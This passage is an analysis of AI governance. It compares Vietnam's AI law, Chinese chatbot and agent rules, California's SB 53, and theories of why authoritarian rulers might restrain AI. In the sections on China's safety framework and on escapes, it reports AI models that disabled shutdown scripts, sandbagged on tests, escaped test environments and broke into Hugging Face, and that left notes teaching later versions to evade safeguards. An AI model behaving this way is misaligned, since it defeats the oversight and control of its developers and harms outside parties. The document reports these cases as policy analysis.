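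Even with perfect data, some rankings could not show whether the type of government predicts AI regulation. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) ranks the AI policies of 80 countries and places Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom at the top. Democracies should do well on this ranking because it rewards democratic values. A high rank also doesn't require a general AI law, since two of the top countries have none.

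### What counts as an AI law

Comparisons across countries depend heavily on what researchers count. The United States passed 25 AI-related national laws between 2016 and 2025, more than any other member of the G20 group of large economies, while South Korea passed 17, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. India passed one, ThePrint reported. The United States leads by this measure, but Comparitech gave it a score of only 4 out of 14, which suggests that it lags behind other countries in regulating AI.

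Both sets of numbers can be accurate because they measure different things. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) explains that the G20 count comes from searches of legislative websites for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". Each law counts once, whether major or minor. Such a search would probably miss China's 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms, which never mentions AI. The method suits countries that regulate by statute but understates regulation in countries that act through agencies, as China does.

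Surveys also disagree about which countries have a law. Comparitech counted 33 countries under comprehensive AI legislation in early 2026, while Fattahi (2026), in *Global Fragmentation of AI Governance and Regulation*, counted around 27 with binding AI-specific laws. Comparitech included China, which has no comprehensive AI statute. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* is meant to cover binding rules, but its five cases include the Canadian and Brazilian bills, neither of which was in force. Researchers who adopt these classifications without checking them could get different results for the effect of regime type, depending on which source they use.

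EU membership creates a similar problem. IPU (2025), the international organisation of parliaments, notes that the EU's AI Act reduces the need for members to pass their own AI laws. Someone who counts only national laws will therefore find little AI regulation in most of Europe. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records Italy as the first member to pass a national AI law, in September 2025.

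### Money, industry and imitation

Regime type also overlaps with other things that might lead a country to regulate AI, such as income. Rich countries are more often democracies and can pay for more regulators. But income does not predict well which countries in the table have a general AI law. The Gulf monarchies are rich and appear to have none, while Vietnam and Kazakhstan are poorer and have one. Wealth also does not explain why South Korea differs from Britain, Canada and Japan, which are rich too.

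Administrative capacity may matter more than income. In McIlvaney's model, income per person had no clear link to the number of AI policies a country adopted, but countries with better digital government adopted more policies in three of the four categories. In the fourth, guidance and regulation, the link was weaker and not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

Having a small AI industry could make a country either more or less likely to adopt strict rules. A government with few AI companies can place much of the cost of such rules on foreign suppliers, which might explain why Vietnam and Kazakhstan acted early. But Australia also imports much of its AI, and in December 2025 it chose a national plan over proposed mandatory safeguards, according to AI Policy Observatory's *all country summaries*. Some critics of Brazil's bill argue that heavy rules would be disproportionate in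 a country that still lags in AI research.

Countries copy each other's AI rules, which makes the effect of regime type harder to isolate. Vietnam and Kazakhstan followed the EU's approach, as did bills in Brazil and Colombia. Statistical tests normally assume that each country decided independently, but several countries that copy the same law provide less evidence than the same number deciding separately. A researcher might also attribute a Vietnamese requirement to authoritarian rule when Vietnam copied it from European democracies.

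Brazil and Vietnam offer a rough comparison of how quickly countries turn copied rules into law. Brazil's Senate president introduced an AI bill in May 2023, the Senate took nineteen months to approve it, and the lower house then had to start its own debate. Vietnam's government drafted its law in three months. Fewer people could block the law in Vietnam, but this compares only two countries, and South Korea's elected parliament passed its AI law before either country had one.

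### How Vietnam adapted the European model

Vietnam, a one-party state, openly looked to democracies for ideas for its AI law. According to Le (2026), in *Vietnam’s New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control*, a technology ministry official said that the law would set a higher level of safety than South Korea's and promote development as strongly as Japan's. The law takes its basic structure from the EU, which sorts AI systems by risk and places the heaviest duties on the most dangerous.

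A company in Vietnam classifies its own AI product as high, medium or low risk. It must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology before putting a high- or medium-risk product into use. High-risk systems also need risk assessments, human oversight, an entry in a national database and reports of serious incidents. Officials will audit these systems routinely, and foreign providers of these systems must have a contact point in the country.

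Vietnam's duty to notify is a form of pre-launch control, but it is weaker than a licence. It applies to medium-risk systems as well as high-risk ones, so it extends to lower-risk systems than the pre-market check in the EU's Act. But the EU's check demands more of high-risk systems, which must pass a conformity assessment against the Act's technical and safety rules before they enter the market.

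The laws differ most clearly in how much discretion they give the government. The EU lists its banned uses in some detail, while Vietnam broadly prohibits using AI "for unlawful purposes" and spreading forged material that threatens national security or public order. Two lawyers whom Le cites think this breadth is intentional because it lets local authorities interpret the ban flexibly. Vietnam's prime minister, rather than its legislature, will issue the criteria for high-risk systems and update them every year. That could help the rules keep up with the technology, but it also lets the executive tighten or loosen them at will.

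Vietnam's other laws show how officials could use that discretion. The Cybersecurity Law forbids "toxic content", which ranges from scams to criticism of the state. In December 2025 a court sentenced the Berlin-based journalist Le Trung Khoa, in his absence, to 17 years in prison for posts against the government. The indictment mentioned deepfakes of Communist Party leaders. Under the AI law, a company whose system produced such images without proper labels could be liable too.

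Vietnam also excludes AI used for national security from the law, and police in Hanoi are installing hundreds of cameras with real-time facial recognition. This exemption is limited evidence about regime type, because 29 of the 33 countries with AI legislation make exceptions for the police, by Comparitech's count, including South Korea and every member of the EU. The European exceptions have conditions, though, such as authorisation for live facial recognition in public places. Kazakhstan bans AI that profiles people by sensitive characteristics, but its authorities reportedly use facial recognition to monitor activists.

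The Vietnamese law provides for public AI infrastructure, training and a development fund, as part of a plan to make Vietnam a high-income country by 2045, so it is not mainly an attempt to slow AI down. Existing systems have 12 to 18 months to comply, and the government had not issued the final detailed rules by late March 2026. Industry groups complained that the consultations were too rushed for a serious response. The government drafted the law quickly, and a more cautious one might have taken longer to work out which systems were dangerous.

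One-party rule plausibly explains the vague bans and the concern with anti-state content that Vietnam added to the European model. It does not explain why Vietnam adopted the model's risk classes, human oversight and incident reports, which elected governments had already written into law.

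## What the rules in China and the United States require

Before opening a chatbot to the public in China, a company must test it, file details with the state and wait for officials to accept the filing. An American company can launch one of the world's most powerful models without anyone's approval, although California requires it to publish documents about catastrophic risk. China therefore demands more before launch, but its officials mostly check the words and images a service produces, and its government has addressed the risk of people losing control of AI mainly through guidance that carries no penalties.

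### A new chatbot in China

China's main rule on chatbots, the Interim Measures of 2023, covers companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. It does not apply to a start-up in Hangzhou that trains a language model and uses it only inside its own office. If the start-up decides to open a public chatbot, it takes on several duties. Some apply before launch and others continue afterwards, Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express. Regulators can also examine how a provider trained its model, including the data and algorithms it used.

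The start-up has to check its training data. TC260, the standards committee, set out how in its 2024 *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative AI Services*, and a national standard based on that document took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 version, reviewers inspect a random sample of at least 4,000 items and must find at least 96 percent of them free of illegal or "unhealthy" information, according to CADE's *Overview of AI policy in 15 jurisdictions*. A sample of that size gives a good estimate of how much common material, such as pornography, the data contains, but it is a poor way to find rare material. If one document in a million explained how to make a virus deadlier, a sample of 4,000 would have a more than 99 percent chance of including none of them.

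The chatbot itself must then pass a test. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, describes companies asking a model thousands of questions on sensitive political and social subjects, from subversion to age discrimination. At least 90 percent of the answers must be "correct". TC260 also requires a chatbot to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer, so a company cannot pass by making the chatbot refuse everything sensitive.

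A failure rate of one answer in ten may be tolerable for biased remarks, but it would be useless for weapons, because one accurate set of weapons instructions could be enough to cause a disaster.

A service that could sway public opinion, as most general-purpose chatbots could, also needs a security assessment, and its provider must file details of its algorithms with the CAC. The start-up applies to the CAC's office in its province, which runs its own tests before the national office decides. The official term is "filing" rather than "licensing", but Sheehan reports that some companies initially waited several months for approval. Others turned to industrial uses of AI after seeing the requirements. He thinks the process has since become smoother because officials who had only a crude understanding of algorithms in 2022 have spent years meeting companies and reviewing their test results.

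Once the chatbot launches, the start-up must label the text, images, audio and video it generates, according to Mint's *China is moving fast on AI. It’s also keeping it in line*. It must also block illegal output, handle complaints and protect children. If it lets users alter a recording of someone's face or voice, the deep synthesis rule requires it to prompt them to notify that person and get consent, according to Asia Society. A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine, suspension of its service or, in serious cases, criminal proceedings.

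### What the tests look for

TC260 attached a list of 31 risks to its 2024 standard. The check on training data covers 29 of them. Eight of the 31 are listed as violations of "core socialist values", the Party's official moral code. These include subversion, separatism and damage to the country's image, but also terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity, which democracies restrict to varying degrees. Nine more concern discrimination, seven concern personal rights such as privacy, and five concern business offences such as leaking trade secrets. The last two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medical advice.

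Only one of the 31 risks, harm to other people's physical or mental health, is directly about bodily harm. None mentions weapons of mass destruction or loss of control, although a question about building a bomb might count under terrorism. Elsewhere in the standard, TC260 advised providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI in making malware and biological or chemical weapons, but it set no pass mark for that advice.

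Counting the listed risks understates how political the rules are. TC260 requires at least 50 test questions for each risk under the headings of socialist values and discrimination, compared with 20 for each of the others. Sheehan also considers information control the main goal of the 2023 rule. Even so, much of the list would be familiar to a European regulator, and it gives Chinese users some protection against discrimination and privacy breaches.

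### Newer rules on companions and agents

Chinese regulators have since begun to address risks that have little to do with censorship. Rules on human-like AI services, such as chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner, took effect in July 2026. The CAC's draft of December 2025 would have made providers remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over the conversation when a user talked of suicide. Companies resisted parts of the draft, and ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* uses the dispute to challenge the common belief that Chinese firms cannot push back against their government.

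China's rules on AI agents are closer to the concerns of researchers who fear loss of control. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" among the security risks of agents. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, according to The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Users should know which decisions an agent makes by itself, and keep the final say. But the requirement to improve is hard to enforce because it sets no minimum standard.

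China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which could supply that level. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. For now, companies have only voluntary guides. In July 2026, TC260 published one on deploying and using agents, and on 18 September it asked for comments on another about developing them.

The standard could matter more for preventing loss of control than any rule China has yet adopted, because an agent can do damage during an ordinary task without producing any forbidden text. But if the standard covers only products on sale, and not agents that a laboratory uses internally, it will leave the same gap as the chatbot rules.

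### Three versions of a safety framework

China's most direct official treatment of frontier risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has issued three times under the CAC's guidance. In the September 2024 version, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out that a future AI would acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. A year later, it added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, along with a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The CAC's website later carried an expert commentary explaining that the principle was meant to protect human survival.

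TC260 released the third version on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, models that deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test, and models that broke out of an isolated test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. In the preface, TC260 calls for vigilance over AI that improves itself, because it might advance beyond what humans can foresee and control.

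These passages resemble what American safety researchers write, but the framework also covers dangers that few of them would call AI safety. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, points out that TC260 lists threats to national ideology and "cognitive warfare" alongside catastrophic risks. TC260 also classes foreign export controls as a safety risk because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. It tells developers not to compromise on safety, but describes innovation as the first priority.

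The framework is guidance. China's foreign ministry told reporters that the new version sets out recommendations, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Zhao notes that TC260 asks developers to check a model's safety during training, but the framework gives no outside evaluator a legal right to be present. Guidance can still matter in China. The same committee's 2024 requirements for chatbots gained force because the CAC used them to decide which services could launch. The CAC could do the same with parts of the framework, but it is not required to.

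### A frontier model in the United States

An American company's duties depend on its revenue and the size of its model, regardless of whether the public will use the model. California's SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. SB 53's main duties fall on companies that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

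A San Francisco company of that size that begins a training run must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its model from theft and uses outside evaluators. The law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The model might do so by helping someone make a weapon, by committing a serious crime without human oversight, or by escaping its developer's control.

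The company must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. It must publish a report on each new model, including its risk assessments, at or before launch, and can then release the model immediately. If a critical safety incident occurs, it must tell the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

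The company writes its own framework, and the state does not set how safe a model has to be. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if the company breaks its promises, makes false statements or fails to report. For any company that faces the law's main duties, $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. A company could comply fully while running a risk that most people would find unacceptable, as long as it described the risk honestly.

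New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is much the same but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has passed a similar law. All three states require leading developers to disclose how they test for catastrophic risks, according to *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026).

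California is moving beyond disclosure towards independent checks. In 2026 it passed SB 813, which sets up a system of independent organisations to verify the safety of AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. A state report published in November recommended making independent checks compulsory throughout training, development and deployment. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would also gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its successor without human input.

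Officials could also order a company to shut down a model at once if they had compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of loss of control. The company could challenge the order in court, but only after obeying it. The legislature would have to approve these proposals, and the state has no such shutdown power now, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

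No US federal statute requires a developer to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk, report on its internal use or ask permission to release it. Ruwitch (2026) reported in *Who should regulate global AI?* that the Trump administration came in promising to be hands-off but has since begun vetting advanced models for cybersecurity risks.

That vetting is voluntary under the June 2026 order. Under an earlier version, the government would have requested models 90 days before release instead of 30. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency are to build classified tests of whether a model can find software flaws or carry out complex attacks. In August the White House announced that it had finished the testing framework but declined to publish the details, according to United Daily News' *白宮敲定AI框架*. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how demanding the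 tests are. Cyber tests also don't show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

### The two systems compared

The table sets China's binding rules beside California's, which are the strictest American rules on frontier models in force, and beside federal practice.

| Question | China | California | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a duty? | Offering a service to the public | Training a very large model; most duties also depend on revenue | Nothing; companies volunteer |
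| Which risks? | Illegal content, discrimination, privacy, harm to users | Mass casualties, very large damage, loss of control | Mainly cyberattacks |
| Training | Rules on data, which officials can inspect | Developer's own published framework | No specific duty |
| Internal use | Little, unless the company also serves the public | Regular risk summaries to the state | No specific duty |
| Launch | Assessment and filing beforehand | Public report, no approval | Voluntary test up to 30 days before |
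| Open release | Unclear | Same report as for a launch | No specific duty |
| Who inspects? | Internet regulator | The developer; the state receives its reports | Federal agencies, by agreement |
| Penalty | Fine, suspension or prosecution | Up to $1 million per violation | None |

China's and California's rules hardly overlap. A small firm that runs a cheap chatbot for students would face the full Chinese process and none of the duties in SB 53. A large company that trained an extremely capable model and let only its own researchers use it would have to report on it in California, but China's chatbot rules would mostly not apply. People who fear losing control of AI worry about the second company.

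Neither China's rules nor California's deal well with a model that escapes during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. China's 2023 measures would not have covered a similar model that was still being tested and had not been offered to the public. In California a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around safeguards can also count, but a break-in at another company that injured nobody might not. Ordinary laws against hacking apply in both countries, but only after the damage is done.

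Which system is stricter therefore depends on the risk. China's rules on misinformation, bias and harm to children using chatbots are much stricter than US federal law, and they apply before a product is released. On catastrophic misuse and loss of control, California imposes light but binding duties, while China mostly issues recommendations. China does have the power to hold back a launch over such risks, but on present evidence it has used that power mainly for other purposes.

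### The gap left by open-weight models

Chinese rules depend on finding a provider to hold responsible. If the Hangzhou start-up runs a chatbot, officials know whom to inspect and can order it to suspend the service. But if it only publishes the model's weights for anyone to download, Zhao thinks it may not count as providing a service to the public. According to CADE, the restrictions also do not cover open-source models that nobody uses to offer a public service.

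A Chinese company that downloads the weights and builds a public chatbot becomes a provider and takes on the usual duties. Someone abroad who downloads the same file has no reason to file anything with the CAC and can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. TC260 acknowledges in its framework that users can remove or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that developers cannot fix every copy once they find a flaw.

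The gap matters more in China than it would in the United States, because Chinese developers have promoted open-weight models while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models closed. According to The Tribune, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026. Openness also has safety benefits. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to analyse the July break-in after finding more tightly restricted American models less useful.

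Many Chinese developers that publish a model's weights also run a public chatbot on it, so the model may well go through the tests anyway. This narrows the gap much more for political content, which the tests cover thoroughly, than for dangerous capabilities, which they barely cover. China's proposed export controls could eventually restrict the release of the largest models' weights.

SB 53 addresses open release more directly, since its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. A company that published a frontier model's weights would therefore owe the same report as one that launched a chatbot. Because published weights cannot be recalled, an effective rule on open release would have to require the important tests before publication and let someone other than the developer act on the results.

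### State inspectors and embedded evaluators

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI laboratories. They would have roughly the same access as an employee, including to the systems that train new models, and could test whether a model had crossed an agreed danger threshold while the company was still developing it. American law does not require this, and China has not proposed it.

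The CAC can examine training data and algorithms, but unlike Amodei's proposal, China's present rules do not give an outside evaluator a continuing role in a laboratory during development. By the time an inspector arrives shortly before launch, the company may have already used the model internally for months, so the inspection would be too late to prevent any harm the model caused during training or in-house research.

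Chinese officials can stop a company from launching, which gives them a clear advantage over evaluators whom a company invites in voluntarily. Those evaluators can only report what they find, unless a law or contract attaches consequences to the report, and the company might end the arrangement. Embedded evaluators would see more than the CAC does, but they would have much less power to act if their access were voluntary.

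Independence is a problem for both the CAC and outside evaluators. The CAC belongs to the Party, so nobody can expect it to publish findings that embarrass the leadership, and it has to enforce censorship as well as safety. An evaluator who depends on an AI company for access or fees has reasons to avoid offending it. California's November proposal tries to reduce this dependence by licensing the verifiers and requiring them to give state regulators their findings unredacted. If the legislature adopted the proposal along with the shutdown power, California would have outside access during training backed by state force, a combination neither country has today.

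### Enforcement so far

The clearest evidence that China enforces its rules is that companies delayed launches. In 2023 Chinese firms held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished its measures, and several released major products soon after the measures took effect. Gândul's *Care este viziunea Chinei pentru supremația în inteligența artificială* reports that when the developer Zhipu applied to list its shares, it warned investors about the substantial burden of complying with six or more AI regulations. This warning also suggests enforcement, since a company has little reason to tell investors about a burden it can ignore.

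The CAC also acts against products already in use. In June 2025 it announced that the first phase of a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 apps and other products and removed about 960,000 pieces of content. This is enforcement on a large scale, but it is little evidence about frontier safety, since the targets included products such as face-swapping tools. There is no well-known case of Chinese officials halting a training run because a model seemed too dangerous.

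Outsiders can't easily tell whether the Cyberspace Administration of China treats companies alike. Asia Society warned in 2023 that vague duties, such as following the correct political direction, let officials decide which firms have broken the rules and when. A launch might be delayed because of a failed safety test, a political concern or the company's poor standing with officials, and the public would rarely learn which.

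American enforcement of rules for frontier AI has barely begun. California does not appear to have fined any developer under SB 53, which took effect only in January 2026, and New York's law has not taken effect yet. After the Hugging Face break-in, 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. They suggested that it might have violated consumer protection laws, and claimed that OpenAI's agents had left notes teaching later versions how to get around safeguards. The Federal Trade Commission is also relying on consumer law in its investigations. These cases could still be costly for the companies, but officials have had to use laws that were not written to deal with AI escaping.

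### Whether China already has the rules American executives want

In *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, an article for The Conversation, Madeline Carr (2026) argues that American executives are calling for things China has already built. She lists evaluation, corporate accountability, risk classification, filing, technical standards and government oversight. She objects to an account in which the United States and its allies design a system of AI governance and China joins last, as the difficult participant. She accepts that Chinese inspections are not the same as Amodei's embedded evaluators, but thinks they perform some of the same functions.

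Carr is right that China has working institutions that the US federal government lacks. Chinese officials have reviewed models before launch for years, and companies have learned to produce the documents those officials want. If China's leaders decided that every public model must pass a test for biological weapons, the CAC could add the test to its existing review, while the US government would first have to create a compulsory process.

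Carr's argument is weaker on what the institutions do. Amodei asks for continuing outside access during training and for checkpoints that activate when a model shows a specified dangerous ability. He also wants governments to slow development if safeguards fall behind. China's binding rules contain none of these. The September 2026 framework, which Carr presents as the latest set of measures, comes closest, but it is guidance. She quotes a Carnegie Endowment description of it as a way to advance frontier safety without "heavy handed regulatory interventions", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that China already has the binding rules the executives want.

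Beijing may also be unable to accept some of the executives' requests as written. Amodei combines slower development with measures to preserve the American lead, including blocking chip sales to China and restricting distillation, the use of one model's outputs to train another. Zhao expects Chinese officials to weigh the safety benefits of this package against the competitive disadvantage. China's failure to adopt it is therefore weak evidence that its leaders do not care about the risks. China's binding rules are better evidence of their priorities, and so far those rules deal much more with the content AI produces for the public than with what a very capable model might do inside a laboratory.

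## Why a ruling party might restrain AI, and why it might not

A ruling party that wants to stay in power has a reason to restrain any AI that could bring it down. But it also has reasons to build AI quickly, since AI can help it watch opponents, arm its forces and keep the economy growing. China's leaders have so far dealt with this conflict by policing the political content of public chatbots while pushing companies to develop and use more AI.

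The argument that survival will make such a party cautious has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A ruling party's first aim is to stay in power.
2. Advanced AI threatens that aim. It can spread information that censors do not control, turn its makers into rival centres of power, put millions of people out of work, and lead to systems that nobody controls.
3. The party can impose heavy costs on companies.
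4. So the party will restrain AI.

A ruling party will not necessarily restrain AI just because AI could threaten its power. Rulers keep armies because they need them, even though an army can overthrow a ruler. The argument for restraint also depends on an unstated premise, that the protection it gives the party's power would outweigh the losses in growth, weapons and surveillance. Most of the disagreement is about this premise.

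### Whose safety a ruler has reason to pay for

Selectorate theory identifies the people whose support a leader needs to stay in power, which the first premise does not. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out the theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They call everyone with a formal part in choosing the leader the selectorate, and the members whose support the leader needs the winning coalition. An elected president needs the support of roughly half the voters, while the leader of a one-party state may need only that of a few thousand senior officials, generals and heads of state companies.

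Leaders can reward their coalition with private goods, such as posts and contracts, which go only to supporters, or with public goods, such as clean air, which benefit everyone. Private goods are the cheaper way to keep a small coalition happy. Spread across a large coalition, the same money gives each member very little, so public goods become the better value. Members of a small coalition also have good reason to stay loyal, because a supporter who helps a challenger into office may not get a place in the new coalition.

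A safeguard against an AI risk that threatens everyone is a public good. Suppose it costs C and is worth b to each of the W supporters a leader needs. The leader could instead divide the money among them, so they prefer the safeguard only if b is greater than C/W, the share each would get. If the safeguard costs $10 billion and is worth $1,000 to each person, a president who needs 40 million voters should pay for it, because dividing the money would give each voter only $250. A ruler who needs 5,000 officials should divide the money instead, because each official would get $2 million.

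A ruler has more reason to restrain AI when it threatens his own position. If a chatbot could help people organise a revolt, he and his supporters might lose everything, so they would want to prevent it even if the public gained nothing. The theory predicts that authoritarian rulers will do a lot about AI risks to themselves and too little about risks to the public, such as unfair lending decisions or bad medical advice. Harm to the public also threatens the ruler if it might cause unrest, but even then censoring the complaints may be easier than preventing the harm.

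Losing control of AI could threaten both the ruler and the public. In the example, 5,000 officials would also want the $10 billion safeguard if it were worth more than $2 million to each of them, and it might well be if it protected them from losing their power or their lives. An autocrat therefore has a motive to guard against loss of control if he believes the danger is real and expects his own spending to reduce it. The theory gives no reason to think he is more likely than an elected leader to believe the danger is real.

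These predictions don't fully fit China, whose chatbot rules also protect users from discrimination and breaches of privacy. The evidence for the theory is also contested. In 2008, the political scientists Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone re-examined the book's statistics and found that many of the effects it attributes to coalition size disappeared once they controlled for democracy. But the distinction between risks to the ruler and risks to the public is useful for interpreting what Chinese leaders have said about AI.

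### What Chinese leaders say they fear

Chen Yixin, who runs China's intelligence service and secret police as minister of state security, gave one of the fullest official accounts of these fears in September 2026, in a magazine published by the CAC, the internet regulator. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen listed six risks and put the threat to "political security" first. He warned that "hostile forces" could use generative AI to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. The other risks were cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, foreign technology controls, the use of algorithms in governing society, and AI in war.

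Most of these dangers come from people who misuse AI, many of them foreign. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) describes Chen as viewing AI risk mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. He complained that Chinese users were leaking sensitive data by putting it into foreign AI products, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). These fears give a government much more reason to censor chatbots and replace foreign products with domestic ones than to slow a Chinese laboratory. Chen did, however, ask for faster progress on laws covering AI research and development.

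Even the fear of uncontrolled information may have eased since 2023. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that officials may now see chatbots as less dangerous. A chatbot's forbidden answer about the 1989 Tiananmen protests reaches one user, whereas a social media post can reach millions. The CAC registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 the year before.

Recently there has been less evidence that Chinese leaders fear AI companies as rivals for power. At a Politburo meeting on future industries in January 2026, Xi Jinping told officials to cultivate leading technology companies and concentrate innovation resources in businesses, according to the official summary translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026). He would be unlikely to give that instruction if he expected the companies to challenge the Party, unless he was confident he could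 control them.

Unemployment is not among Chen's six risks. Premier Li Qiang came closer to the subject in November 2026, when he warned against letting people become "mere appendages of technology" or letting AI worsen social divides (The Standard, *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit amid tech breakthroughs*, 2026). The Party has reason to worry about jobs. Youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, and the government temporarily stopped publishing the figure. But the weak economy led officials to loosen AI rules in the hope of faster growth. Fear of unemployment can therefore push a government towards more AI, even though AI may itself destroy jobs.

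Chinese officials have begun to warn about loss of control more often and more specifically. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges", according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). In July 2026 he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai by calling for monitoring, early warnings and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control", according to the *Full text* published by state media (Xi, 2026). On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, The Tribune reported. Xi repeated the phrase about human control to President Trump in November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

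Specialists interpreted the Shanghai speech in DigiChina's *Forum*. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies thinks it contains Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. But she cautions that "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. She is not sure Xi shares international safety researchers' worry that a model might pursue aims its makers did not intend. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noticed that Xi discussed safety prominently, whereas Chinese leaders used to leave it to the end of a speech. But she also thinks Chinese leaders want to show that they share foreign audiences' concerns, so the change in tone may be partly diplomatic.

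Some earlier reports overstated the Party's alarm. The Diplomat wrote in late 2024 that a Party plenum had listed rogue AI among the most serious threats to the country's future. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the plenum's decision document called for a system to supervise AI safety, a much milder commitment. For months afterward, there were no clear signs of a government-connected AI safety institute.

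The second premise is therefore partly true. Chinese leaders see AI as a political danger and increasingly acknowledge that people could lose control of it, but they say much less about the power of their own AI companies or about mass unemployment.

### What the Party gains from AI

Chen has also spent years promoting the technology he now warns about. In 2021, when he was secretary-general of the Party commission that oversees law enforcement, he toured Guangdong province and told police and other officials to use more AI and big data, The Star (2021) reported. He gave rising uncertainty at home and abroad as the reason. Political insecurity can therefore lead a government to buy more AI as well as to restrict it.

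Police demand also supports AI companies. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues in The Strategist's *Authoritarian countries’ AI advantage* that domestic surveillance gives Chinese AI companies a steady customer. She cites research by the economist David Yang and others, who found that Chinese AI companies with government contracts tend to be more innovative and commercially successful. The researchers attribute this to the public and private data that the contracts let companies use.

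Cheng and Lim (2025) dispute part of this explanation in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*. They find that contracts and regulations tightly restrict how companies may use government data, and that companies often rely on public, synthetic or proprietary data instead. If they are right, police contracts may give AI companies less data than Zhang suggests, but the contracts still bring in money.

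Military uses give a ruling party another reason to press ahead with AI. In April 2026 Chen described military AI as a key front in great-power rivalry, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026). A party that believes this cannot treat powerful AI only as a threat to its rule, because falling behind rivals might also endanger that rule.

The Party's official aims include both development and security. Chen (2026), in *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development*, describes "coordinating development and security" as a major principle of the Party's governance. A minister can cite this principle to argue for more restraint or for less, so it does not show what the government will do when the two aims conflict.

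### The campaign against technology companies

The best evidence for the third premise is the Chinese government's campaign against its own technology companies from 2020 to 2022. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba and the dominant figure at its financial affiliate, Ant Group, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Within two weeks officials suspended Ant's share sale, which was about to raise more than $34 billion. They then forced the company to restructure, and Ma largely disappeared from public view.

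Other companies soon faced similar treatment. Regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and opened a cybersecurity investigation into Didi, a ride-hailing company, immediately after it listed its shares in the United States. State bodies took board seats in some technology companies, and new rules eliminated much of a for-profit tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars. The Carnegie Endowment takes this as a sign that the leadership was willing to accept what it saw as short-term economic costs for the sake of ideological control.

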